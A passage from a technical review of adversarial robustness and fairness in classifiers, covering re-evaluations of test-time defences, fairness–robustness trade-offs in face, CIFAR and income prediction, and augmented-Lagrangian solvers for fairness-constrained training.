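The proof covers much smaller alterations than the attacks on MixedNUTS. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by up to 8/255 can move the image by 1.74 in straight-line distance. Even at a smaller radius of 1.5, the method certified only 13% of CIFAR-10 images. But certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, unlike the robust accuracy of MixedNUTS.

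### Defences that adapt at test time

Many other add-ons have no such proof. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defenses that run an extra computation on each input to clean up the image or adjust the model. None clearly improved on the best ordinary robust models, and the original papers had overestimated the robustness of all nine.

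Five of the defences started from a model that was already robust. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255.

| Defence | Originally reported | Re-measured | Model without the defence | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: adds a layer designed to cancel small changes | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary: alters the image to raise confidence in the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
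| AID-Purifier: alters the image until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Hedge defence: alters the image to make all classes less likely | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive purification: alters the image to restore its expected structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Four of the five defences made the model less robust. Several of the tests used only 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points may be partly chance, but AID-Purifier's loss of 5.5 points is less likely to be. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness. The best of these raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but it needed 176 times the usual computation. Ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40% without slowing the model down.

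The original tests failed because Anti-adversary hides the gradients that many attacks rely on. It strengthens whatever answer the model gives first, so it cannot change that answer, apart from rare rounding effects. Under an attack that uses only the model's chosen class, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without Anti-adversary.

SODEF's apparent gain came partly from AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when it fails to fool a model. The original researchers had attacked the underlying robust model and tested the full defence on the resulting images, so most of those images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated this test and measured 60.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.2% when they kept the most damaging alterations, even those that had failed to fool the underlying model.

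In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) tested SODEF and Anti-adversary on another robust CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.2% with SODEF and to 58.7% with Anti-adversary. Their own add-on instead raised it to 60.7% without extra computation per input. It edits only the last layer's weights, keeping only the combinations of features that contribute most to each class. The add-on cannot replace a robust model, because on a standard model the same kind of edit lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5% and raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 1.0% to 4.4%.

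### How to test an add-on

Croce and colleagues recommend comparing any defence with the same model without it, under several kinds of attack:

- alterations designed against the underlying model, including those that failed to fool it;
- attacks that need no gradients and use only the model's scores or answers;
- gradient attacks on the complete system, with a smooth approximation for any step that blocks gradients;
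- attacks that average over many runs, if the defence uses randomness;
- a new attack designed for the particular defence.

MixedNUTS does no extra optimisation at test time, but the same concerns apply. Replacing the standard model's probabilities with only its predicted class blocks gradients, and the transformation makes some of the robust model's gradients very small. Bai and colleagues therefore guided their attack with a smoother copy of the mixture, which used the standard model's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypassed the transformation. Without the bypass, the mixture's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, so it seemed more robust than the robust model it was built from, which had 42.67%. With the bypass, the mixture's accuracy was 41.80%, and the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no further failures.

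## Age prediction from faces: equal error rates and resistance to attack

Most studies of fairness adjustments measure the loss of accuracy but don't test whether the model becomes easier to attack. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran and colleagues studied this with networks that estimate a person's age group or ethnicity from a photograph. They found that equalising error rates can move the decision boundary into a region with many inputs, so small alterations to the photographs change more of the network's answers.

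The theory in this work concerns a single threshold, which an operator can move after training, so it also applies to changes made to a finished model. In the experiments, the researchers imposed fairness while training the networks, so those results do not come from such changes. Both the theory and the experiments use *accuracy parity*, which requires every group to have about the same error rate.

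### Three thresholds for one score

Suppose a model uses a single number to classify people as younger or older, and answers "older" when the number is above a threshold θ. The two groups are the same size. The numbers for younger people follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and those for older people follow one with mean +1 and standard deviation 3. An attacker can shift anyone's number by up to 0.1.

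The most accurate threshold is where the two curves have the same height:

exp(−(θ + 1)²/2) = ⅓ exp(−(θ − 1)²/18).

Taking logarithms gives 8θ² + 20θ + 8 = 18 ln 3, so θ is 0.49.

The fair threshold θ gives both groups the same error rate, so it must be the same number of standard deviations from each mean. Solving θ + 1 = (1 − θ)/3 gives θ = −0.50.

The worst attack raises every younger person's number by 0.1 and lowers every older person's by 0.1, which shifts the means to −0.9 and +0.9. The robust threshold is therefore the most accurate threshold for those means. The equation becomes 8θ² + 18θ + 6.48 = 18 ln 3, which gives θ ≈ 0.59.

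The table adds a compromise that allows a gap of 25 points between the groups' error rates.

| Threshold | Errors, younger | Errors, older | Average error | Boundary error (points) | Average distance to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (0.49) | 6.8% | 43.3% | 25.0% | 1.4 | 1.99 |
| Gap of 25 points (0.11) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.8% | 1.8 | 1.87 |
| Fair (−0.50) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 2.4 | 1.79 |
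| Robust (0.59) | 5.6% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 1.3 | 2.03 |

With the fair threshold, boundary error comes from the 3.6% of younger people whose numbers are between −0.6 and −0.5 and the 1.2% of older people whose numbers are between −0.5 and −0.4, an average of 2.4%. With the most accurate threshold, the shares are 1.4% of younger people and 1.3% of older people. Younger people's numbers cluster around −1, so moving the threshold left to help older people puts it closer to where most younger people's numbers are.

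Tran and colleagues proved that the three thresholds always come in this order when one group is more spread out than the other, within limits on the spread and the attack. With these means and this attack, the result holds as long as the wider curve's standard deviation is no more than about 5. If the spreads were equal, all three thresholds would be at zero and there would be no conflict.

They also proved that no threshold between the two means has a smaller average distance to people than the fair one. This is because if the groups are the same size and equal shares of each fall on the wrong side, half of all people are below the threshold. The threshold is then the median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to everyone.

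Partial fairness raises the average error much less than exact equality does. Narrowing the gap from 36 to 25 points adds 0.8 points to the average error, and closing the rest adds another 5.0. The Lagrange multiplier is about 0.13 at a gap of 25 points and 0.25 at exact equality, so narrowing the gap from 1 point to 0 adds about twice as much error as narrowing it from 26 to 25.

### What the example leaves out

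Robust error, the sum of ordinary and boundary error, rises by 6.9 points when the operator moves from the most accurate threshold to the fair one. Of these, 5.8 points are ordinary errors, which occur without an attack. The change in threshold raises the error rate under attack from 8% to 34% among younger people, but lowers it from 45% to 32% among older people, the worse-served group.

The theorem also assumes that group and label coincide, with everyone in one group younger and everyone in the other older. Equal error rates therefore mean only that the model mislabels younger and older people at the same rate. Equal opportunity cannot be tested, because the two groups have no label in common. In lending, by contrast, both groups contain people who would repay and people who would default, and a lender can move each group's cut-off separately. For a small attack, the boundary error is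 roughly the attack limit multiplied by the density of correctly classified people at the cut-off. A lender can estimate this error before moving the cut-offs by counting the applicants just on either side of each proposed one. That count may be lower or higher than at the current cut-off.

### The experiments on faces and other images

UTKFace is a collection of more than 20,000 small photographs of faces. Tran and colleagues trained networks to sort them into nine age bands or five ethnic categories, though they noted that predicting such characteristics from a face is flawed and raises serious ethical concerns. They also used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In every task, the classes to be predicted were also the protected groups.

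The experiments used ResNet-50, VGG-13 and a small network with three convolutional layers. One fairness method penalised differences between each group's loss and the average loss. Another gave extra weight to the groups with the highest losses. The attacks were PGD, with a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and RFGSM, a gradient attack that starts with a random step and limits the change to each pixel.

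As the fairness requirement became stricter, the groups' error rates moved closer together, ordinary errors generally rose, and the estimated average distance to the boundary fell sharply. Exact distances are hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers used the difference between its two highest class probabilities as a proxy. This difference measures confidence, which can fall without the boundary moving closer to the images. Boundary errors under attack are more direct evidence, and they were up to 9% larger in the fair networks, which the paper describes as a relative increase. In the threshold example, boundary error rises by about three-quarters, so the effect seems to be much weaker in real networks.

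Most of these networks had no defence against attacks, and stronger attacks fool them almost every time, so a fairness constraint can make a visible difference only under weaker ones. The researchers also combined adversarial training with the fairness penalty on UTKFace. Training against stronger attacks moved the images away from the decision boundary but caused more errors on unattacked images. A stronger fairness penalty moved the images closer to the boundary again.

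Their remedy is to change how training counts mistakes. Common loss functions grow without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme members of the more varied group can pull the boundary a long way. The *ramp loss* stops at 1:

min(1, max(0, 1 − Y·f)),

where Y is the true label, +1 or −1, and f is the model's score. If the label is +1 and the score is −5, the ramp loss is 1, the usual logarithmic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. In the vast majority of tests, networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than those trained with the standard loss. It cannot remove the conflict in the threshold example, though, because that example already counts every mistake equally. It also requires further training, so it doesn't help someone who can only move a threshold.

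There is less direct evidence about post-processing. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied 12 fairness methods to the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data and concluded that a trade-off between fairness and robustness is inevitable. They included only three post-processing methods, partly because such methods usually replace a model's probabilities with bare decisions, which prevents standard attack tests. Even then, an attacker may be able to target the underlying score. Their robustness measures also included attacks that guess whether someone's record was in the training data, which test privacy rather than resistance to altered inputs.

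### How robust training widens gaps between classes

In the threshold example, the robust and fair thresholds lie on opposite sides of the most accurate one. Making the model robust therefore widens the gap between the groups from 36.5 to 38.9 points, while average error barely changes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this for the same kind of example with many features in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. The wider gap therefore need not be only a by-product of the lower average accuracy that usually comes with robustness.

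They had first noticed the wider gap when comparing ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of training images. The table shows error rates under attacks of size 8/255 for the two classes with the highest error after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
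|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

On unaltered images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, although errors roughly tripled in both classes. Under attack, the gap grew from zero to 48 points, but it started at zero only because the ordinary network got every image wrong. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for all four classes, with the smallest gain for cats.

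Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that networks with different designs and training settings mostly had trouble with the same classes. They attribute this at least partly to similarity between classes, such as cats and dogs. The survey *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that biased representations from a network's earlier training may also be a cause. That would matter to anyone who fine-tunes a released model.

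These classes are kinds of object, not groups of people, so the results are only indirect evidence about discrimination. They matter directly for safety if a driving system performs poorly on the class "pedestrian".

### Narrowing the gaps

The simplest remedy gives the weaker classes more weight in training. Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight after each pass through the data if its accuracy was below average and lowered it otherwise. In an adversarially trained network, this reduced the largest shortfall in clean accuracy from about 30 points to about 10. Robust accuracy for cats rose by around 7 points, but the average over all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average, which means that much of the equality came from lowering their accuracy.

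Xu and colleagues did better with a method called Fair Robust Learning. It starts from a network that has already gone through adversarial training and trains it further, so it is a post-hoc modification by fine-tuning. For every class it sets two limits:

- natural error ≤ average natural error + 5 points, and
- boundary error ≤ average boundary error + 5 points.

Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm updates the multipliers from the errors on held-out images and uses them as weights in the next round of training.

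Extra weight reduced natural errors in the weak classes but was not enough for boundary errors. Putting more weight on the boundary error of the class "deer" lowered it but raised that class's natural error. The researchers therefore tried training the weak classes against stronger attacks instead, up to 16/255. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, which differ slightly from those in the previous experiment.

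| Method | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| More weight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Stronger attacks | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

With both changes, errors under attack fell for the worst class and on average, but clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, all four error rates fell. However, the five-point limits did not hold on the CIFAR-10 test images. The worst class's natural error was 6.5 points above average with extra weight alone and 9.8 points above with both changes. The researchers measured robustness only with PGD, so stronger attacks might cause more errors.

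Later methods adjust other parts of training. *DAFA* (2024) reports that moving the boundary between a hard class and a similar one, such as cats and dogs, helps the hard class more than moving its boundary with dissimilar classes. *FERD* (2025) describes several methods that train a smaller network to imitate a robust one. One of these gives difficult classes more weight, and another adjusts the confidence of the training labels for each class. An operator can also combine fairness, robustness and accuracy in a single optimisation problem.

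### Checking finished models class by class

Someone who receives a finished model may want to find its weak classes without attacking it. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, did this for 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and five robust ImageNet models. For each image, they subtracted the highest wrong-class score from the right-class score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted negative results as zero, multiplied by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, and averaged the results for each class.

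"Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" was the weakest for the other four. Two of the ImageNet models had positive overall scores but scored zero to three decimal places on at least one class.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally, but this depends on how one measures inequality. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap between classes scored 0.158 on its strongest class and 0.047 on its weakest, while the model with the highest overall score had 0.654 and 0.335. The second model's gap is almost three times as wide, but its weakest class scores more than twice as high as the first model's strongest. The ratio between its strongest and weakest classes is also lower, at 2.0 compared with 3.4. Across the 17 models, those with higher scores usually had a wider absolute gap but less relative inequality, which the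 researchers measured with a version of the Gini coefficient. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend focusing on the worst-served class, and by that standard the second model is better.

The score depends on a model's confidence on unaltered images, although the researchers present it as a guaranteed lower bound on how much an image must be altered to change the model's answer. An ordinary network can be almost certain of its right answers and still fail under a tiny attack, so a high score on its own is weak evidence of robustness. The score and attack tests ranked the CIFAR-10 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 after calibration. The score is therefore more useful for finding weak classes in models known to be robust than for deciding whether a model is robust.

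### When fairness and robustness improve together

The fairness measures so far in this case compare groups on unaltered inputs or compare how many errors an attacker can cause in each group. An attacker may instead want to make the model unfair. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, designed attacks that raise the scores of people in the advantaged group and lower those of people in the disadvantaged group, whatever the true answers are. They tested the attacks on a network that predicted sex from CelebA photographs, with younger and older people as the groups. The attacks widened the gap between the groups' true-positive rates from 3 points to 86.

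A robust model limits this damage because the attacker can change its outputs only a little. Chai and Wang derive a bound that makes the connection clear for demographic parity, with the gap measured in average scores:

gap under attack ≤ gap without attack + average change in group A + average change in group B.

If the original gap between two groups is 3 points and an attack can move each group's average score by at most 5 points, the gap under attack can't exceed 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 points. Fairness methods reduce the original gap, and adversarial training reduces how far an attack can move each group's average.

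The experiments covered CelebA, Adult, COMPAS and German credit. Networks with a fairness method but no adversarial training, including those with post-processed outputs, became much less fair under attack. Adversarial training against ordinary attacks on accuracy reduced this loss of fairness, and combining it with a fairness method reduced it further. One successful combination applied group-specific thresholds to the outputs of an adversarially trained network, so an operator who already has a robust model can add the fairness step without retraining it. On the Adult data, training against attacks on fairness also made the network's accuracy more resistant to attack.

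These findings are compatible with those of Tran and colleagues because the two studies measure fairness under different conditions. Tran and colleagues equalise errors on unaltered inputs, which can require moving the boundary towards a dense group. Chai and Wang measure how much the gap grows under attack, and a model whose outputs hardly move will keep roughly the gap it started with, small or large. Xu and colleagues improve both in another way, by training the weak classes against stronger attacks instead of only moving the boundary between them and the other classes. An operator who can only move a shared threshold can't use either kind of training, and the result depends on how many people are close to the new threshold.

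## Income prediction: accuracy, robustness and fairness in one optimisation

A training algorithm can optimise accuracy, robustness and fairness together as one constrained problem. Rivas and Frank (2026) did this for income prediction in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They trained every model under the constraint from the start rather than modifying a finished model. But they kept the robust training fixed while tightening a fairness budget in steps, so the results show what was lost at each step.

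The researchers used 45,222 records from the Adult dataset and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was sex, which the dataset records with only two values. The models did not receive it as an input, but the researchers used it to calculate the constraint during training and to compare the groups afterwards.

An attacker could alter six numbers in a record, including age, weekly hours and capital gains, but not categories such as occupation. The attack limit ε is the most the attacker could change each number, measured in standard deviations.

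The problem is to

minimise loss under attack, subject to (men's average score − women's average score)² ≤ τ.

With a budget of τ = 0.015, average scores can differ by up to √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. A score is the model's probability that a person has a high income, and the averages cover the attacked records. Robustness could be the constraint instead. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) took this approach in an image experiment, limiting the loss under PGD attack.

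### One round of the solver

The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a second term to the ordinary Lagrangian, which grows with the square of the violation. *FairALM* (2020) had already used it for group fairness. If g is the squared gap minus τ, the Rivas and Frank version minimises

loss under attack + λg + (μ/2) × max(0, g)².

The multiplier λ starts at 0 and the penalty weight μ at 1. Each round has four steps:

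1. For each batch of 32 records, PGD alters the records to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to lower the whole expression.
2. After a pass through all the training data, the solver attacks every training record again and calculates g.
3. It replaces λ with λ + g, or with zero if the sum is negative.
4. If the constraint is still violated and g is more than a quarter of the previous violation, it doubles μ.

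Suppose that τ is 0.015 and the first round ended with a violation of 0.020, so λ is 0.020. After the second pass, the average score is 0.30 for men and 0.12 for women. The squared gap is 0.0324, so g is 0.0174 and λ rises to 0.0374. Because 0.0174 is more than a quarter of 0.020, μ doubles to 2. These updates raise the pressure on the squared gap, λ + μg, from 0.037 to 0.072.

If the violation stayed at 0.0174 for ten more rounds, λ would gain only 0.174, but μ would grow by a factor of 1,024. The quadratic term therefore accounts for most of the penalty when λ rises slowly. Once the gap is within the budget, the quadratic term disappears and λ starts to fall.

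The researchers also checked the model on validation data after each round. Among the versions that met the budget on that data, they kept the one with the lowest loss under attack. All 30 constrained runs produced at least one version that met the budget.

### Starting from a trained model

An operator could start this solver from the weights of a finished model instead of random ones. That would require access to the weights, records with known incomes and sexes, and separate validation data. The model would not have to meet the budget at the start, because the solver raises λ and μ until it does. Other solvers may need a better starting point. *ALDER* (2026) proposes another augmented-Lagrangian method, and its experiment on Adult began from a point that already satisfied the constraint.

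The operator would also have to generate new attacks as the weights changed. Rivas and Frank instead tried training on a fixed collection of the original records and ten sets of copies altered to fool an ordinary model. New attacks reduced the resulting neural network's balanced accuracy to 4.5%, compared with 74.2% when training used fresh attacks. Nothing in the objective keeps the new model close to the old one, so preserving the old model's behaviour would require another term, such as the anchor that Kira and colleagues used for place recognition.

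### What each budget cost

Rivas and Frank tested logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They ran every setting three times, with different random splits of the data and different starting weights, and tested the resulting models at four attack strengths from 0 to 0.3.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. A model that classifies nobody as a high earner scores 50%. The table compares ordinary training, robust training, and robust training with τ = 0.015. "Attacked" refers to results under an attack with ε = 0.3. Gaps are the value for men minus the value for women, in percentage points.

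| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, unaltered | Parity gap, attacked | True-positive gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic, robust | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic, robust with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
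| Network, robust | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Network, robust with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Robust training almost stopped the attack from widening the parity gap, but it didn't reduce the original gap of about 19 points. The reported rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes. A perfectly accurate model would therefore have a gap of 20 points, and a model could only achieve demographic parity by misclassifying some people.

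Robust training lowered logistic regression's balanced accuracy on unaltered records by 2.4 points, and the budget lowered it by another 4.9. For the network, the losses were 0.7 and a further 3.2 points. The constrained logistic model would be more accurate overall than the ordinary one only if attackers altered more than about 70% of records. For the network, the threshold is about 32%.

Tighter budgets cost more, as these results under the strongest attack show.

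| τ | Permitted gap in average scores | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Logistic: parity gap | Logistic: true-positive gap | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: parity gap | Network: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 15.8 | 70.7% | 15.4 | 9.8 | 73.1% | 14.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.020 | 14.1 | 69.2% | 11.9 | 3.0 | 72.1% | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 12.2 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |
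| 0.010 | 10.0 | 65.3% | 6.3 | −8.1 | 69.9% | 7.3 | −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 59.0% | 0.25 | −19.9 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 |

For logistic regression, the first reduction in the budget lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.4 points for each point of parity gap removed, and the last lowered it by about 1.1. At the tightest budget, its balanced accuracy under attack was 59.0%, five points below that of the ordinary model with no defence. The gap of 0.25 points is an average of positive and negative gaps across three runs. The standard deviation was 1.6 points, so at least one run must have favoured women.

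The constraint reduced accuracy mostly by moving scores relative to the fixed cut-off of 50%, and it worsened the ranking only slightly. Under attack, the AUC (the chance that a random high earner gets a higher score than a random other person) fell from 0.857 for the robust logistic model to 0.840 at the tightest budget. Balanced accuracy fell by 13 points over the same range. Cruz and Hardt found much the same with models trained for fairness on census data. A different cut-off might recover some of the accuracy, but it would also change the parity gap.

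### Why the true-positive gap changed sign

Robust training alone found a larger share of high earners among men than among women. Tightening the parity budget reversed this. As in the lending example, a group's positive rate is tp + f(1 − p), where p is its base rate, t its true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Subtracting the women's rate (marked 1) from the men's (marked 0) gives

parity gap = p₀(t₀ − t₁) + (1 − p₀)(f₀ − f₁) + (p₀ − p₁)(t₁ − f₁).

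The table applies this formula to the logistic model on unaltered records, using the group rates that Rivas and Frank report. The figures are in percentage points.

| Source of the parity gap | Robust training | With τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true-positive rates | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| Difference in false-positive rates | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Difference in base rates | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.5 | 9.1 |

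The third part can fall only if the model becomes worse at distinguishing high-earning women from other women. Otherwise, the first two parts have to become negative for the total to reach zero. Even with no false positives among men, the second part would be only about −1.7, so the first would have to be −6.7. That requires a true-positive rate 21 points lower for men than for women. The result under the tightest budget was close to this, with a true-positive gap of −17.9 points and a remaining parity gap of 1.3.

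The reversal therefore depends on the unequal base rates. Rivas and Frank prove that if both base rates are 50%, a model can satisfy exact demographic parity with a gap of any size between the groups' true-positive rates. In the most extreme case, a model approves every qualified man and every unqualified woman, and nobody else. Each group then has a positive rate of 50%, but the true-positive rate is 100% for men and zero for women.

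They also give an exact condition for a change of sign. If the true-positive gap starts at e, it becomes negative when

change in women's rate − change in men's rate > e.

For logistic regression on unaltered records, the starting gap e was 17.3 points. The budget of 0.015 raised the women's rate by 4.5 points and lowered the men's by 15.8, a relative shift of 20.3 points, so the gap became −3.0. For the network, the shift was 17.4 points and the starting gap was 8.7. The condition is simple arithmetic and would hold for any data, but it is useful for showing which group's rate moved.

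Fewer positive predictions for men accounted for nearly 90% of the reduction in the parity gap in the constrained logistic model and 78% in the network. The constrained logistic model correctly identified 42 of every 100 high-income men, down from 58, and 45 of every 100 high-income women, up from 40. The result is largely levelling down, but not purely so, because some women gained.

### Limits of the experiment

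Three runs are too few to show at which budget the sign changes. Under the strongest attack with τ = 0.015, the logistic model's true-positive gap was −6.5, 3.1 and −4.8 points in the three runs. Each test set contained only about 340 women with high incomes, so chance could easily move their true-positive rate by two or three points. The sign changed in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, run and attack strength.

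The training attack was also weak. Its nominal limit was 0.3, but it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move each number by at most 0.10, while the tests used changes of up to 0.3. For logistic regression, the test attack can hardly be improved, because the worst change moves each number as far as possible in a direction that depends only on the sign of its weight. A one-step attack gave the same results as the ten-step one. A better attack on the network might find more errors. Neither attack is realistic, since it can change a person's years of education without changing the education category in the same record.

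Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the fairness budget but without attacks, so their results cannot show whether robust training increases the accuracy lost to achieving parity, as the movement of the boundary in the age-prediction example might suggest. They also did not try a fixed fairness penalty, so the experiment gives no evidence that their updates work better than one. All the results come from a single dataset with one protected attribute.

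### Smooth limits and hard decisions

The budget applies to average scores, but the parity gap depends on how many scores exceed 0.5. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the squared gap in scores would be 0.0004, well within the tightest budget. The model would still predict a high income for every man and no woman. *fairret* (2023) warns that applying a cut-off to scores with equal averages can cause the same problem.

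Training uses scores because the number of people above a cut-off changes in jumps. A tiny change in the weights usually changes nobody's decision, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to improve them. Researchers therefore replace the jump with a smooth function, but some of these functions work poorly. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined methods that use the raw score. Adding the same amount to everyone's raw score leaves the difference between the group averages unchanged but can change how many people in each group pass the cut-off.

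The problem was worse with flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 Adult records and found that tightening the smooth limit had no effect on the true gap unless they also kept the classifier simple. A flexible model can meet the limit by changing a few people's scores a lot, which hardly affects the number of positive decisions.

A steeper function is closer to the real decision. Let t be a person's raw score minus the cut-off. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises gradually from 0 to 1, and replacing t with 50t makes the rise much sharper. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give a bound for such functions. If every value is within γ of 0 or 1, then

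true parity gap ≤ smooth parity gap + γ.

With a smooth gap of 3 points and γ = 0.02, the true gap is at most 5 points. In experiments on Adult and a law-school dataset, the researchers limited the ratio of the groups' positive rates. Models trained with the ordinary sigmoid fell well short of the required ratio, while those trained with the steeper sigmoid matched it closely.

A steep function has the drawback of being almost flat away from the cut-off. At t = 0.2, the slope of the steeper sigmoid is about a hundredth of that of the ordinary one, so people only a short distance from the cut-off have little influence on training. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) warns that too steep a function makes training harder for this reason. Khatti and colleagues did not have this difficulty with their own solver, but they found that imposing several limits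 together can reduce accuracy. On Adult, accuracy was 81.4% with one fairness limit and 75.7% with two. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate as the one with two limits.

Another solution, from Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, is to update the weights using the smooth version of the constraint and the multipliers using the true one. In the income solver, this would mean calculating g from the actual rates of positive predictions after each pass. λ would then keep rising while the true gap exceeded its limit, even if the smooth gap did not.

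### Losses that are not convex

The quadratic term also helps with a problem that the plain Lagrangian cannot solve. In the earlier cosine example, with sin x limited to 0.5, the correct multiplier is 0.58, which gives the Lagrangian a second derivative of −0.87 − 0.58 × 0.5 ≈ −1.15 at the answer. The answer is therefore at a peak of the Lagrangian, and an algorithm that minimises the Lagrangian will move away from it.

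Adding (μ/2)(sin x − 0.5)² raises the second derivative by μ cos² x, which is 0.75μ where sin x = 0.5. When μ is above about 1.5, the peak becomes a valley and the algorithm can settle there. The same change steadies the multipliers in practice. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, trained a small model on COMPAS while limiting how much its predictions depended on race and gender. The multipliers oscillated with the plain Lagrangian but moved more smoothly with the augmented version. The share of predictions that changed when a person's recorded gender was changed also fell, from 7.6% to 1.5%.

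Boero and colleagues proved that the augmented method can find the exact constrained solution even when the loss is not convex, but some of their conditions are difficult to meet. The losses must have smooth second derivatives, which rules out the network that Rivas and Frank used because its units switch abruptly between off and on. Each round must also find nearly the best possible weights for the current multipliers, which no algorithm can guarantee for a neural network. In addition, Rivas and Frank apply the quadratic term only to violations, whereas the standard method keeps it when the model is slightly inside the limit. Their version therefore lacks the added curvature inside the limit.

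Squaring the gap also causes a problem when τ, the limit on the squared gap, is small. If reducing the gap by one unit raises the loss by P, reducing the squared gap by one unit raises it by P/(2√τ). This rate grows without bound as τ approaches zero, so exact parity has no finite multiplier. Stating parity as an equation, gap = 0, avoids this. Most theory covered only upper limits until *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extended it to equations.

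*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) found no existing solver with guarantees for the general problem. It compared four solvers on 17,917 census records from Oklahoma, with a limit on the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. A smoothed augmented Lagrangian gave one of the best compromises. On new data, it reduced the average deviation in positive rates from 9.8 to 8.3 points and raised the error rate from 20.9% to 22.3%. A solver that switches between lowering the loss and reducing the violation met the limit best, but equal losses are only a rough substitute for equal decisions, and its deviation in positive rates was 10.3 points, no better than with ordinary training.

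Larger models may make the problem easier to solve. In an experiment in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), increasing the model's capacity reduced the final violation by up to a factor of ten.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that these difficulties do not favour fixed penalties, since a penalised loss is just as non-convex. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a network's weights. A constrained method can reach such a target in one run, and in their tests each constrained run took only 2–5% longer. A multiplier that keeps growing is also a useful sign that the model may be unable to meet the limit. Barthakur and Chamon add that tuning penalties by trial and error stops working with even a moderate number of requirements.

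Kliachkin and colleagues found some support for this when they divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status. The results of penalised training depended heavily on the penalty weight, while the constrained solvers were less sensitive to their settings. With the chosen weight, the penalised model met all five limits on the training data but eventually broke one on new data.

### Limits that fail on new people

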